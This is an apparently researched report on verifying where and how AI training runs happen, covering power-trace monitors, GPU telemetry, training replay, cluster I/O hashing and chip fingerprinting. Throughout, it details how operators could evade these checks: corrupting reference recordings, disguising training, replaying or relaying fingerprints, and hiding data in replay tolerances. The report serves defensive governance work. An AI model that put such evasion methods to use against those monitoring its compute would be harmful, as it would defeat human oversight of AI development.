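A monitor fails loudly when it raises alarms on declared work. When both sets of recordings contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can see from the alarms that something is wrong and record the missing workload.

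A monitor can also fail without such a warning. Kimpson trained the forest on decode alone but included idling in the recordings that set the threshold. Idling was missing from the forest's training data, so it scored high and raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so its record looked even cleaner than the working monitor's. An inspector could cause this failure by leaving a workload out of one set of recordings, even if nobody cheated.

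An operator can also cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records the reference windows. The threshold allows 5% of these windows to score above it. When 18 windows of training were added to the 340 that set the threshold, they made up just over 5% of the total, enough to use up that allowance. Detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell to zero. Bhatia and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in vehicles.

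A verifier can check whether the monitor has silently failed by having the GPU run a known training workload. The monitor with the misplaced idle recording flagged 0.17% of ordinary training, compared with 100% for the working monitor, so one test would have exposed the fault. But the monitor with 18 added training windows would have passed, because it still flagged at least 99.66% of ordinary training even though it missed the disguised run.

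Including model training in the recordings that the forest learns from had a narrower effect. When full fine-tuning (further training that adjusts all of a model's parameters) made up 7% of the recordings, the monitor completely missed a separate full fine-tuning run. It still caught every window of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lighter method that trains a small set of added parameters, so a test with LoRA would have given false reassurance. The test workload therefore has to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about, which is difficult when the operator chooses how to disguise that work.

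The better protection is to make sure the reference is genuine. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and that the reference span several sessions. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a template have the same problem, because the comparison is worthless if the template is not a real warhead.

### Reading from inside the chip or outside the building

GPUs already measure their own power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models. A random forest distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. The method needs no new hardware and does not slow the GPU down.

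But the readings pass through the operator's software, so an operator could invent them or replay those of a permitted workload. Rahman and Tajdari's result depends on secure monitoring software and on chips that sign the readings and protect them from tampering. Signing relies on stored keys, which an outside sensor does not need. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* does not assume that the host or the GPU is trustworthy, and studies how timing and memory measurements change when other work shares the chip.

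An outside meter can also detect activity that the GPU's own readings don't include. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the power drawn at the wall with the power the GPU reported. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall reading was 68 to 80 watts higher than the GPU's. With several of the disguises, it was 180 to 230 watts higher because they kept the computer's main processor busy.

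A single meter on a building's supply would be far easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined this option with simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which uses less power. This cycle takes about a second and appears as a peak in the spectrum of the power reading.

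The peak moves, since one slow or overheated component delays every GPU in the run. A test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs with a steady cycle, but 23% when the cycle drifted by 0.4 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues therefore divide the reading into short frames and look for the best path from frame to frame. The score of a path is

V = (1/N) × (Σ Lⱼ − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|)

where N is the number of frames, Lⱼ the height of the path above the typical level in frame j on a logarithmic scale, and kⱼ the number of the frequency band that the path occupies. Each move to a neighbouring band costs one point, so a slowly drifting peak scores well, while random noise has to jump about and scores badly.

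This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows. The meter must take at least two samples a second, each averaged over half a second or less. If it averaged over a full second, each reading would cover about one whole cycle, so the high and low phases would cancel out.

The facility method detects a rhythm regardless of its cause. A batch of inference jobs that start together could have a similar cycle, and the power controller on a single A100 produced its own oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. The inference half of the simulation also relies on the researchers' own model, which they have not checked against a real data centre.

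### Detection under disguise, and its price

All four studies tested cases in which the operator tries to make training look like something else. The table gives each study's result for the disguise that was hardest to detect.

| Study | Sensor | Detection | Cost of the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one GPU's cable | 48–88% of traces; at least 98% with an added rule | 34–69% of training speed |
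| Kimpson | Probe on one GPU's cable | At least 99.9% of windows | Not reported |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The GPU's own readings | 42.6% | Not reported |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of day-long runs | No speed, but 93% more computation |

The studies tested different disguises, so the rows are not a ranking. Kimpson's near-perfect figure comes from disguises that did not adapt to the detector and did not include the type that hurt detection most in the two studies with classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari's 42.6% comes from an adversary who had inspected an earlier version of the classifier. Across all 20 families of disguise, their average detection rate was 92.2% for a family excluded from the classifier's training.

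Gargiulo and Kulp caught three of their four disguises at least 99% of the time with a classifier that had learned from the other disguises. For the fourth they added a rule that looks for the brief drop in current during an optimizer update. It measures the depth of the drop as

depth = 1 − (lowest level of the envelope) / (median level)

In the disguised traces the depth was typically 0.68, so the fluctuations fell to about a third of their usual size. The rule raised detection to at least 98%, but it added some false alarms on recordings the researchers had not used to set it. They designed the rule after seeing which disguise the classifier missed, so a new disguise might need another rule.

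The slowdown a disguise causes matters as much as the detection rate. Gargiulo and Kulp measured speed losses of 28% to 69% across all four disguises and four models, which means a disguised run takes from about 1.4 times to more than three times as long. That could strongly deter a developer in a race, even where detection is uncertain.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can spread out the extra energy that training uses compared with inference, or train less, but cannot eliminate it. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times the energy of inference on it.

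The facility simulation complicates this argument. Its most effective disguise made learning less efficient without slowing the GPUs. In tests with a small language model, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. Kimpson and colleagues do not know whether that penalty would hold for the largest models. Watching for longer also helped the verifier, who missed the disguise in most five-minute windows of meter readings but caught 87% of runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

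### From the kind of work to the amount

For compute accounting, the verifier also needs to know how much work the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to measure this with outside sensors.

The simplest is to count the hours during which chips were active and assume that the operator used them efficiently. The declared work then explains

chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

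where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose that each of Alder's chips has a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and that training M took 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, this explains 6.94 million of the 7.44 million chip-hours in March. At 50%, it explains only 5.56 million.

The choice between those figures determines whether the verifier or an honest operator bears the risk of a wrong estimate. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator secretly achieves 50%, the operator can use nearly 1.4 million chip-hours for other work. The same number of hours looks suspicious if the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator achieves only 40%. Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate and suggest that the verifier could help honest operators reach it.

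Another way is to estimate the number of operations from the energy the chips consumed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that energy alone gives only a very rough estimate, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter measures. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

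Even if the verifier knows the format of the declared work, it has to allow for the most expensive honest run. The energy that a cheaper run saves could pay for hidden work. As a fraction of the chip's capacity, the hidden work that a power reading cannot exclude is

β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and b is an allowance for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. With the measured values and h = 0.42,

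β = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.

This is the worst case, since a higher h leaves too little time on the chip for hidden work. The bound exceeds 1 because some number formats allow more operations per second than the declared one. So a verifier with only a power meter and the declared format cannot rule out hidden work equal to the chip's declared capacity. The bound combines several worst cases that might not occur together, but in a test the researchers ran hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity without exceeding the energy limit of an honest run.

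The bound falls to 0.059 if several conditions all hold. The verifier must re-run the declared work on similar hardware and know the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. The hidden work must also use at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads that the researchers measured, on a chip that is already warm and loaded. No deployable method yet gives the verifier the clock speed, and without it the bound stays near 1 even if the verifier re-runs the work.

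The remaining method is to check that each active chip-hour has the physical signature of some declared workload. Kimpson's experiment is the closest test of this, and its results are much better than those for counting operations. A power trace therefore seems better for identifying the kind of work a chip did than for measuring the amount. It could also support the efficiency assumption, because a change that raised utilisation might alter the signature. However, Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might compress a declared workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature. Nobody has tested whether this is possible.

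### Other days and other chips

Kimpson recorded decode in five runs on four different days. The monitor flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each at the very start of a run. That is good evidence of stability over a few days, although three of the runs were part of the reference. Idling was less steady. The monitor flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next.

A short reference from one day did much worse, flagging 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from its own run. Five days of data also provide little evidence about the months that an agreement would cover, during which components age and software changes.

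Kimpson did not test whether signatures transfer between chips. The method does not need them to, because it records the reference on the same GPU that it later monitors. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier record signatures on its own trusted hardware, so that the operator has no access to the reference. This works only if two chips of the same model produce nearly the same signature.

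Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on eight GPU models, and it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. This is somewhat encouraging, because two units of the same model should differ less than two different models do. However, their classifier only had to recognise training in general, from nine readings a second apart, and a check against declared work has to make a finer distinction. In Kimpson's experiment, the threshold was 0.629 and the lowest score of the hardest hidden run was 0.658, so a small shift between units could change the result.

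The closest measurement of that shift comes from Kimpson and colleagues' study of hidden computation. They repeated their energy measurements on three more A100s, and the figures agreed to within 2% to 3%. A uniform difference of that size would not affect the signature check, which ignores the overall size of the current. But the figures describe energy per operation, and two chips could use the same energy per operation while their power circuits shape the current differently.

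An experiment to test whether a classifier transfers between GPUs would have to run identical work on each one. Kimpson also trained a classifier on 300 new traces that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design, using the same GPU and probe as in the main experiment. It labelled all of the declared prefill as training and caught 0.6% of the hardest hidden run. The GPU was the same, but the new traces differed from the main recordings in their workloads and recording sessions. A test that changed all three could not show which one caused the errors.

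If signatures vary between units, the verifier can record a reference for each chip. Kimpson's recording took about 1.4 hours and covered three simple workloads. Repeating that on all 10,000 of Alder's chips would use about 14,000 chip-hours, or only 0.2% of the cluster's capacity for March. The verifier would also have to make sure that no chip did any hidden training during its recording.

The single-GPU studies also leave out most of the features that distinguish large training runs. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, so its trace has none of the pauses in which GPUs exchange results. Those pauses may help the verifier, since Rahman and Tajdari detected disguised training on up to eight GPUs at least 99.6% of the time. But Baker and colleagues expect that measuring every chip precisely may require redesigned servers, and nobody has tried using one current probe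 on several GPUs at once.

Differences in supply current between units would make it harder to share one workload reference among many chips, but they could also serve as the missing electrical device fingerprint. Recording the same declared work on a few dozen H200s over several months, with the same kind of probe, would provide evidence on both effects.

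## Linking a recognised chip to the run it is said to have done

Suppose a verifier correctly fingerprints one chip in Alder, and a current probe on the same cable correctly indicates that the chip is training a model. The fingerprint proves only that the chip responded at one moment, and the current proves only that something on that cable was doing a certain kind of work. The verifier still doesn't know whether the chip helped to produce M, because training a different model of similar size could give much the same evidence.

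To close this gap, the verifier needs evidence about the particular computation and a way to link that computation to the chip. Most published proposals supply only the evidence.

### Re-running part of the run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that operators keep a transcript of every training run. It would contain the settings, the data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). At first the verifier would receive only hashes of these files. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible, so the operator couldn't change the transcript later without the verifier noticing.

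The verifier then selects some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. Starting from checkpoint Wᵢ, it runs the next k steps on the recorded data and accepts the segment if

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

where Wᵢ₊ₖ is the operator's next checkpoint, W′ᵢ₊ₖ is the verifier's result, the double bars give the distance between them, and ε allows for small numerical differences. For a model with three weights, results of (0.50, −1.20, 0.80) and (0.50, −1.21, 0.80) are 0.01 apart.

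Partial re-running happens on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier can learn whether the segments match without seeing the operator's data. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it is one to five years away.

A match shows that the recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier re-runs k segments at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

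1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Checking 29 segments gives a 95% chance of detecting fabrication if a tenth of the segments are fabricated, but if only 1% are, the same chance requires 299 checks. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) derives this bound and reports measurements that roughly agree with it. The bound holds only if the operator can't predict which segments will be checked. In the paper's system, the operator commits to a hash of its checkpoints after each pass through the data, and the segments are then chosen using a random number generated only after that commitment.

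They also tried to judge runs from statistics recorded during training, which would take less computation for each submission. No detector they tested rated fabricated runs that copied the statistics of genuine ones as more suspicious than honest runs. A plausible training log is therefore poor evidence that the training happened. But their largest models had only about 500,000 parameters, and the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mostly because the verifier did its own reference run.

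Large runs are harder to check because the tolerance ε leaves room for false transcripts. Shavit notes that other researchers had already defeated proof-of-learning, the 2021 method the proposal builds on. An audited operator is also a tougher opponent than that method was designed for, since it has the true transcript to work from and may spend more on a false one than the original training cost. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for deceptive code and data as an open problem.

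In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) remove the tolerance. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and published what an outsider needs to repeat any training step and get exactly the same bits. Their software forces every machine to add numbers in the same order, round in the same way and draw the same random numbers. They also fixed the order of the data so that one machine can repeat a step that a cluster performed.

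This shows that exact replay is possible well beyond toy models, though fixing the order of additions slows the computation somewhat. *OVIG* (2026) cautions that exact replay is difficult to deploy in heavily optimised training, because the necessary changes can raise the cost or alter the training environment. Even with exact replay, a verifier who skips most steps could miss a backdoor, since Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant one. They propose that many independent auditors divide the steps among themselves until they have covered the whole run.

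### Why a correct replay does not identify the chip

An auditor can repeat a step of OPEN-1B on an NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple chip and get identical weights, so the weights can't be used to identify the hardware that produced them.

Much the same is true without special software if the verifier uses the same model of chip, because healthy chips of the same model make the same rounding errors. *EigenAI* (2026) relies on this to check the outputs of AI models, and requires operators and verifiers to use identical GPU models and compatible software. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. In tests on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it matched every bit and required no information about the original GPU beyond its type.

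If a verifier re-runs a hundred segments of M and they all match, M probably came from the declared recipe, but either Alder or another cluster could have run it. Early hashes help date the checkpoints. If the verifier received a checkpoint's hash on 10 March, the checkpoint existed by then, although the operator could have computed it earlier and somewhere else.

Shavit's proposal adds a step that links a run to a chip. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the work and hash the piece in memory. It would store the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. When an inspector reads the hash, the operator would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them. The piece contains millions or billions of numbers,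 so an unrelated run would almost certainly not produce the same ones.

This method gives the most direct link between a chip and a run of any of these proposals. However, it shows only that the weights were in the chip's memory at a random moment, which is slightly weaker than showing that the chip computed them. It also depends on firmware that the operator might alter. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, and relies on inspectors to find the damage. The inspector also checks the chip's serial number to confirm that the operator has presented the right chip. A device fingerprint could strengthen that check, because a serial number is only a stored value.

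*Training Witnesses* (2026) combines signed attestation with replay. The verifier rejects the record if the attestation doesn't come from a known version of the software. It then checks that the final model belongs to the record and re-runs a sample of the updates. This links evidence about the machine to evidence about the computation, but the machine's identity rests on stored keys, so an operator who extracted them could undermine that link. A device fingerprint can't easily replace the keys, because a physical pattern can't sign a particular checkpoint as a key can.

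### Testing whether a GPU is occupied

A verifier can also test whether a chip has room for undeclared work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a test in which the verifier fills much of a GPU's memory with random data. The verifier then sends a new number at unpredictable intervals of up to two minutes, and the GPU has to compute an answer from both the number and the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to free up space, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection and the answer comes late.

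On an H100 with 60 GB of test data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which made the two cases easy to tell apart. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU forced out part of the test data, and the answers became visibly slower.

The paper also describes puzzles that take longer when other work competes for the GPU. One kind uses large matrix multiplications and slows down most when a language model is using the GPU's matrix units. Another uses long chains of calculations that have to be done in order, and is more sensitive to work on the general-purpose units. The solving time gives some indication of which part of the chip is busy. However, the puzzles have to run continuously, which uses power and slows down honest work.

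The memory test hardly slows the chip but takes up most of its memory. An H100 commonly has 80 GB, so a 60 GB test would leave little room for a genuine training run. The test is therefore more suitable for a chip that the operator declares idle than for one that is supposed to be training M.

A correct answer on time shows that a GPU of the expected model held the verifier's data, but not which individual GPU it was. The researchers present the tests as indicators of activity, not proof of correct execution, and have not set thresholds or measured error rates. Kimpson and colleagues add that such schemes run their probes on the operator's untrusted hardware.

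If the verifier could be sure that the answer and a matching fingerprint came from the same chip, they would be evidence that the chip had little memory free for a large model at the time of the test. That would help rule out hidden work, but it would not show that the chip had worked on M.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring the whole cluster instead of its chips. Devices on every data link between the cluster and the outside world would hash the contents of all traffic in both directions. The verifier would receive the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. These hashes are the "fingerprints" of the title, and they have nothing to do with manufacturing variation.

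Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator must give the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared models and inputs produce the recorded outputs. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would detect it about 96% of the time, however much traffic there is.

The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters copy the light in a fibre, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the operator hasn't changed them.

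If all this works, the verifier can tie outputs to a cluster and limit how much unexplained information leaves it. The operator could still run an undeclared computation inside, but would have trouble getting the result out. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring stops information from leaving by other routes, such as radio or power-line signals.

They also assume that a later replay can account for the outputs. If the replay has to tolerate small numerical differences, an operator can hide information in them. The researchers estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

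200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak out in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully used and that the operator controls every output. Still, it shows that exact replay, which would shrink the leak towards zero, matters as much here as it does for checking training.

Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. It focuses on clusters that answer customers' requests and doesn't cover chips that the operator hides elsewhere. It also doesn't limit information hidden in incoming data, so it would provide better evidence about what left Alder than about where M was trained.

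### When the individual chip matters

Many rules don't depend on which chip did the work. If an agreement limits the operations used to train any one model, the verifier can check M's transcript by replay and then count the operations in it. For everything else, Baker and colleagues propose combining partial re-running with compute accounting, so that the checked runs must add up to the compute use that outside sensors indicate. If the verifier knows about every chip the operator has, it doesn't matter which of them trained M, because the work counts towards the same total.

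This argument fails if the operator trained M on a hidden cluster and declared it as Alder's work for March. Every replayed segment would match, and every chip in Alder would have the right fingerprint. At 40% utilisation, M would appear to account for 6.94 million of Alder's chip-hours, although all of them had been available for other work.

To expose this, the verifier would need evidence of what Alder was doing during March, such as workload signatures or a record of its traffic. Energy readings alone would not be enough. Kimpson and colleagues' limit on hidden work assumes that the declared work ran, and they acknowledge that a power meter can't confirm that it did.

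The identity of individual chips matters for other reasons. A rule may apply to a particular chip, perhaps because a government allowed its export on certain conditions. An operator might present one chip twice to make a cluster look complete. An inspector who picks a chip at random has to know that the operator handed over that chip and not a more convenient one. In each case, the verifier needs to know which chips are present, but not which of them computed a particular part of M.

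### Sampling a cluster

The verifier doesn't have to fingerprint all 10,000 chips in Alder. Suppose that 5% of them are not the enrolled ones, and that the verifier tests 60 at random. The chance of finding at least one wrong chip is about

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954.

Sixty tests would work about equally well in a cluster of 100,000 chips, because the chance of finding a wrong chip depends mainly on the share of chips that are wrong. If that share is small, finding one takes far more tests.

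| Wrong chips among 10,000 | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 59 |
| 100 | about 290 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |

These figures assume that a wrong chip always fails the test. If 5% of the chips are wrong and half of those pass, 60 tests find a wrong chip only 78% of the time. If imitation always works, even testing all 10,000 chips finds no wrong ones.

At a false-reject rate of 0.2%, a sample of 60 genuine chips has an 11% chance of producing at least one failure, and at 1% the chance is 45%. A single failure should therefore lead to another test or a physical inspection before anyone accuses the operator.

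The operator also must not know the sample in advance, or it could pass the check with only 60 genuine chips in the right places. An operator who suspects the verifier of picking chips for other reasons may not accept a sample the verifier chooses in secret. Cankaya and colleagues describe a coin-flip protocol that could help, although they use it to fill in parts of network messages. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the two numbers together determine the result, so neither side can steer it.

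Even a clean sample leaves some room for cheating. If 500 enrolled chips were somewhere else throughout March, running at the same speed and utilisation as in the accounting example for M, they could perform

500 × 744 × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 5.4 × 10²³ operations.

Shavit gives a similar figure, 5.76 × 10²³, for training Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. That is about 5% of the work that went into M. Whether a sample of 60 is enough therefore depends on the smallest hidden run the agreement is meant to catch.

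Shavit uses sampling to look for chips that took part in a forbidden run. Some of those chips won't have logged any weights during the run, so the verifier has to inspect slightly more of them. For a run that lasts exactly one inspection period, Shavit's formula reduces to

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

where n is the number of chips to inspect, p the desired chance of detection, q the share of chips in the run, f the average number of logs per chip per day, and T the length of the run in days. With one log every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of logging at least once in 30 days. If 5% of the chips took part, the verifier has to inspect 62 for a 95% chance of detection, compared with 59 if every chip had left a log. Infrequent logging is therefore cheap for the verifier, and it also interrupts the operator less.

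Shavit estimates that inspectors worldwide would need to make roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips within 30 days of its end. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### Identity and work in the same experiment

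No published experiment appears to have measured a chip's fingerprint and verified its work during the same run. Researchers have done each part separately on H200 GPUs. Tee and Happel told 24 H200s apart but did not check any other work on them. Kimpson checked declared work on a single H200, with no other units to distinguish it from.

Alpay and Alpay come closest, because they measured a GPU's map of memory delays while it was busy. They kept an RTX PRO 6000 at full load with 80, then 90, then 60 GiB of data in memory. Within a run, each map's correlation with the first stayed above 0.9998, and the average delay was about 350.5 cycles with either 80 or 90 GiB. A verifier might therefore be able to identify a chip without stopping its work. But the experiment tested only whether the map was stable, not whether the GPU was doing a declared computation.

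Tee and Happel's method would be harder to use during training. It needs all of the GPU's processing units at once, so training would probably have to pause for each 2.9-second reading. The verifier would learn which chip produced the fingerprint during the pause, and would have to infer that the same chip did the training before and after it. A current probe left on the cable throughout could support that inference by recording when training stopped, when the fingerprint program ran and when training resumed. An experiment combining the probe and the fingerprint would have to test how reliable this is, including cases where the fingerprint comes from a device other than the one doing the training.

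## Whether another device could pass as an enrolled accelerator

The figures for recognising individual GPUs come from ordinary chips, so they don't measure how often deliberate imitation would succeed. An operator who wanted a chip to appear to be in Alder's racks while it worked somewhere else would need another device to give that chip's answers.

A match is good evidence that the enrolled chip is present only if the answer is fresh and came from the device under test, nobody predicted or simulated it in time, the enrolment was honest, and nobody altered the reading on its way to the verifier. Researchers have proposed safeguards for all of these conditions, but the amount of evidence for them varies widely.

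### Fresh answers

Another device can replay a fixed fingerprint. Li and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a verifier could not use the 256-bit string from their design directly for authentication, because anyone who had it could store it in another device and impersonate the original. This attack copies only the output, so it works however hard the transistors are to copy. They planned to extend the design so that each GPU would answer many different challenges.

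The same objection applies to the map of memory delays that Alpay and Alpay measured. The map hardly changed in six hours, which makes it good for recognizing a device but also means that a recording would look much like a new measurement. Alpay and Alpay expect that a dishonest provider might replay evidence from another machine, and they attach hashes of the code, settings and results to each map. The hashes reveal later changes to a record but can't show that the host measured the map honestly.

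Tee and Happel avoid replay by sending a new seed for every check, chosen from a set too large for anyone to record all the answers in advance. At 2.9 seconds per run, a chip could process a million seeds in about 34 days, but 2³² seeds (about 4.3 billion) would take about 395 years. Using more chips wouldn't speed this up, because each chip produces different answers.

The scheme needs no secret on the chip, but the verifier has to keep its list of seeds secret because it can use only the seeds it recorded at enrolment. An operator who obtained a list of 260 seeds, enough for five years of weekly checks, could record every answer in about 13 minutes.

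Challenges should also come at unpredictable times, as they do in the memory test from *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. If the operator knew when the next challenge would arrive, it could use the memory for something else and restore the test data just in time.

### Answers that nobody can predict in time

Tee and Happel's scheme is secure only if no one without live access to the chip can work out its answer before the time limit, even if they have the fingerprinting program and other GPUs' answers to the same seed. Tee and Happel call this condition difficult and do not claim to have met it. They expect establishing it to take several rounds of adversarial testing and further development.

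Their experiment with 16 seeds showed only that the answers differ, not that nobody could predict the answer to a new seed.

Research on PUFs shows why this distinction matters. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, describe the arbiter PUF, in which two electrical signals race through a series of stages. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals swap paths at one stage, and a circuit at the end records which signal arrives first. The answer is

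r = sign(Σ wᵢxᵢ)

where wᵢ is the difference in delay between the two paths at stage i, xᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the challenge, and "sign" gives +1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one. Suppose that there are three stages, with delay differences of 5, −2 and −4 picoseconds. If every x is +1, the total is −1 and so is the answer. If the challenge changes the middle x to −1, the total becomes 3 and the answer is +1.

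An arbiter PUF with 64 stages has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible challenges, far too many to record. Yet apart from noise, 64 delay differences determine all the answers. Karimian (2026) warns in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* that a large set of possible challenges doesn't by itself make the answers unpredictable.

Researchers learned to predict an arbiter PUF's answers to new challenges from a modest number of earlier answers. Designers responded with more complicated circuits, but according to Fei and colleagues, researchers broke the 2018 Interpose PUF in 2020 and the 2020 heterogeneous feed-forward PUF in 2024. They add that PUFs have often passed standard tests of randomness shortly before someone found a way to predict them.

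Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) physically copied a PUF based on a common type of computer memory, and the copy gave the same response as the original.

Fei and colleagues argue that the absence of a known attack is not evidence of security, because a new design may look strong only until someone adapts an existing attack to it. They instead calculate how well an adversary using any learning method could predict the next answer from the answers already seen. They do this by considering the possible circuits that would have given those answers and working out what each would give next.

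This calculation uses a mathematical description of each design. No comparable description of the race inside an H200 appears to be public, which would make the chip harder for an outsider to simulate. But this secrecy is weak protection against an adversary who might obtain the manufacturer's documents.

The H200's answer is also a long list of numbers, whereas an arbiter PUF gives a single bit. A longer answer is harder to guess but reveals more about the chip each time. An imitation wouldn't have to be exact, because the verifier has to tolerate some noise from the genuine chip. It would pass if its distance from the enrolled record was within the threshold.

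A time limit can protect a fingerprint even if simulation is possible. Rührmair (2009), in *SIMPL Systems*, discusses a theoretical device whose complete numerical description is public. Anyone could simulate it, but any digital simulation would have to run detectably slower than the device. *Hardware-Based Public-Key Cryptography with Public Physically Unclonable Functions* (2009) proposes PUFs that would take a very long time to simulate even with ample computing power. Such devices don't depend on hiding how they work, but they would be deliberately designed to be slow to simulate, which GPUs are not.

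A simulation of the H200 would have to finish within the 2.9 seconds the chip takes, plus any allowance for delay. No published study appears to have measured how long an accurate simulation would take, or established whether one is possible.

### Answers from the chip under test

A fresh, correct answer can still come from another device. Alpay and Alpay describe a relay in which a chip in a forbidden place forwards the verifier's challenge to a machine in a permitted place, then returns that machine's reply. A check based only on network delay could accept the reply. They argue that a fingerprint check would reject it, because the machine that produced it does not have the enrolled chip's map of delays.

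That argument is good if nobody can replay or predict the map. But Alpay and Alpay did not test a relay. The small comparison of two L40s suggests that maps can differ between devices of the same model, but it didn't involve an imitator.

A fingerprint gives no protection if the relay leads to the enrolled chip. If the operator moves the chip out of Alder and leaves a machine there that forwards challenges to it, the fingerprint still matches because the enrolled chip produces the responses. Only the extra delay could reveal the relay.

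Tee and Happel treat the program's running time as part of the scheme's security because an operator who made the program run faster, by improving the code or raising the chip's clock speed, could use the time saved to hide a greater distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Cutting 1% from a 2.9-second run saves 29 milliseconds, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km in each direction.

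Ordinary variation in running time causes a similar problem, because the verifier has to allow for it. The running time would have to be predictable to within one millisecond, or about 0.03%, to keep the resulting error below 100 km. Tee and Happel do not report how much it varies. A time limit on such a long run seems unlikely to distinguish Alder from a building a few kilometres away, since 10 km adds only a tenth of a millisecond to the round trip.

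The puzzles in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* are also meant to discourage operators from passing challenges to other hardware. They need large amounts of fast memory or the matrix units of a modern GPU, which puts ordinary processors at a disadvantage. The researchers give only qualitative ratings, "medium" or "high", for how hard each puzzle would be to outsource.

### An honest enrolment

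Tee and Happel propose enrolling chips before sale, which keeps the operator out of enrolment. Their experiment used GPUs that were already in cloud providers' machines, so it tested whether chips could be recognised, not whether enrolment was secure. Chips that operators already own would need a different procedure.

Enrolment before sale works less well if the operator is a state with influence over the chip's designer or manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction and checking who owns them and where they are. This could help a verifier detect chips swapped between the factory and the data centre, but it doesn't show that the enrolment measurements were taken honestly.

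The enrolment records also need more protection than a list of public keys, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them. A verifier checks a fingerprint against a recorded answer, and anyone who steals the record could use it to answer the corresponding seed. Karimian lists trust in enrolment among the problems that arise when PUFs become part of a larger system.

Later updates to the record carry the same risk, as the attack on retraining in vehicles showed. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording of workload signatures. Doing so would also help with device fingerprints, although an observer can't tell which chip is inside a case by looking at it.

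### An unaltered reading

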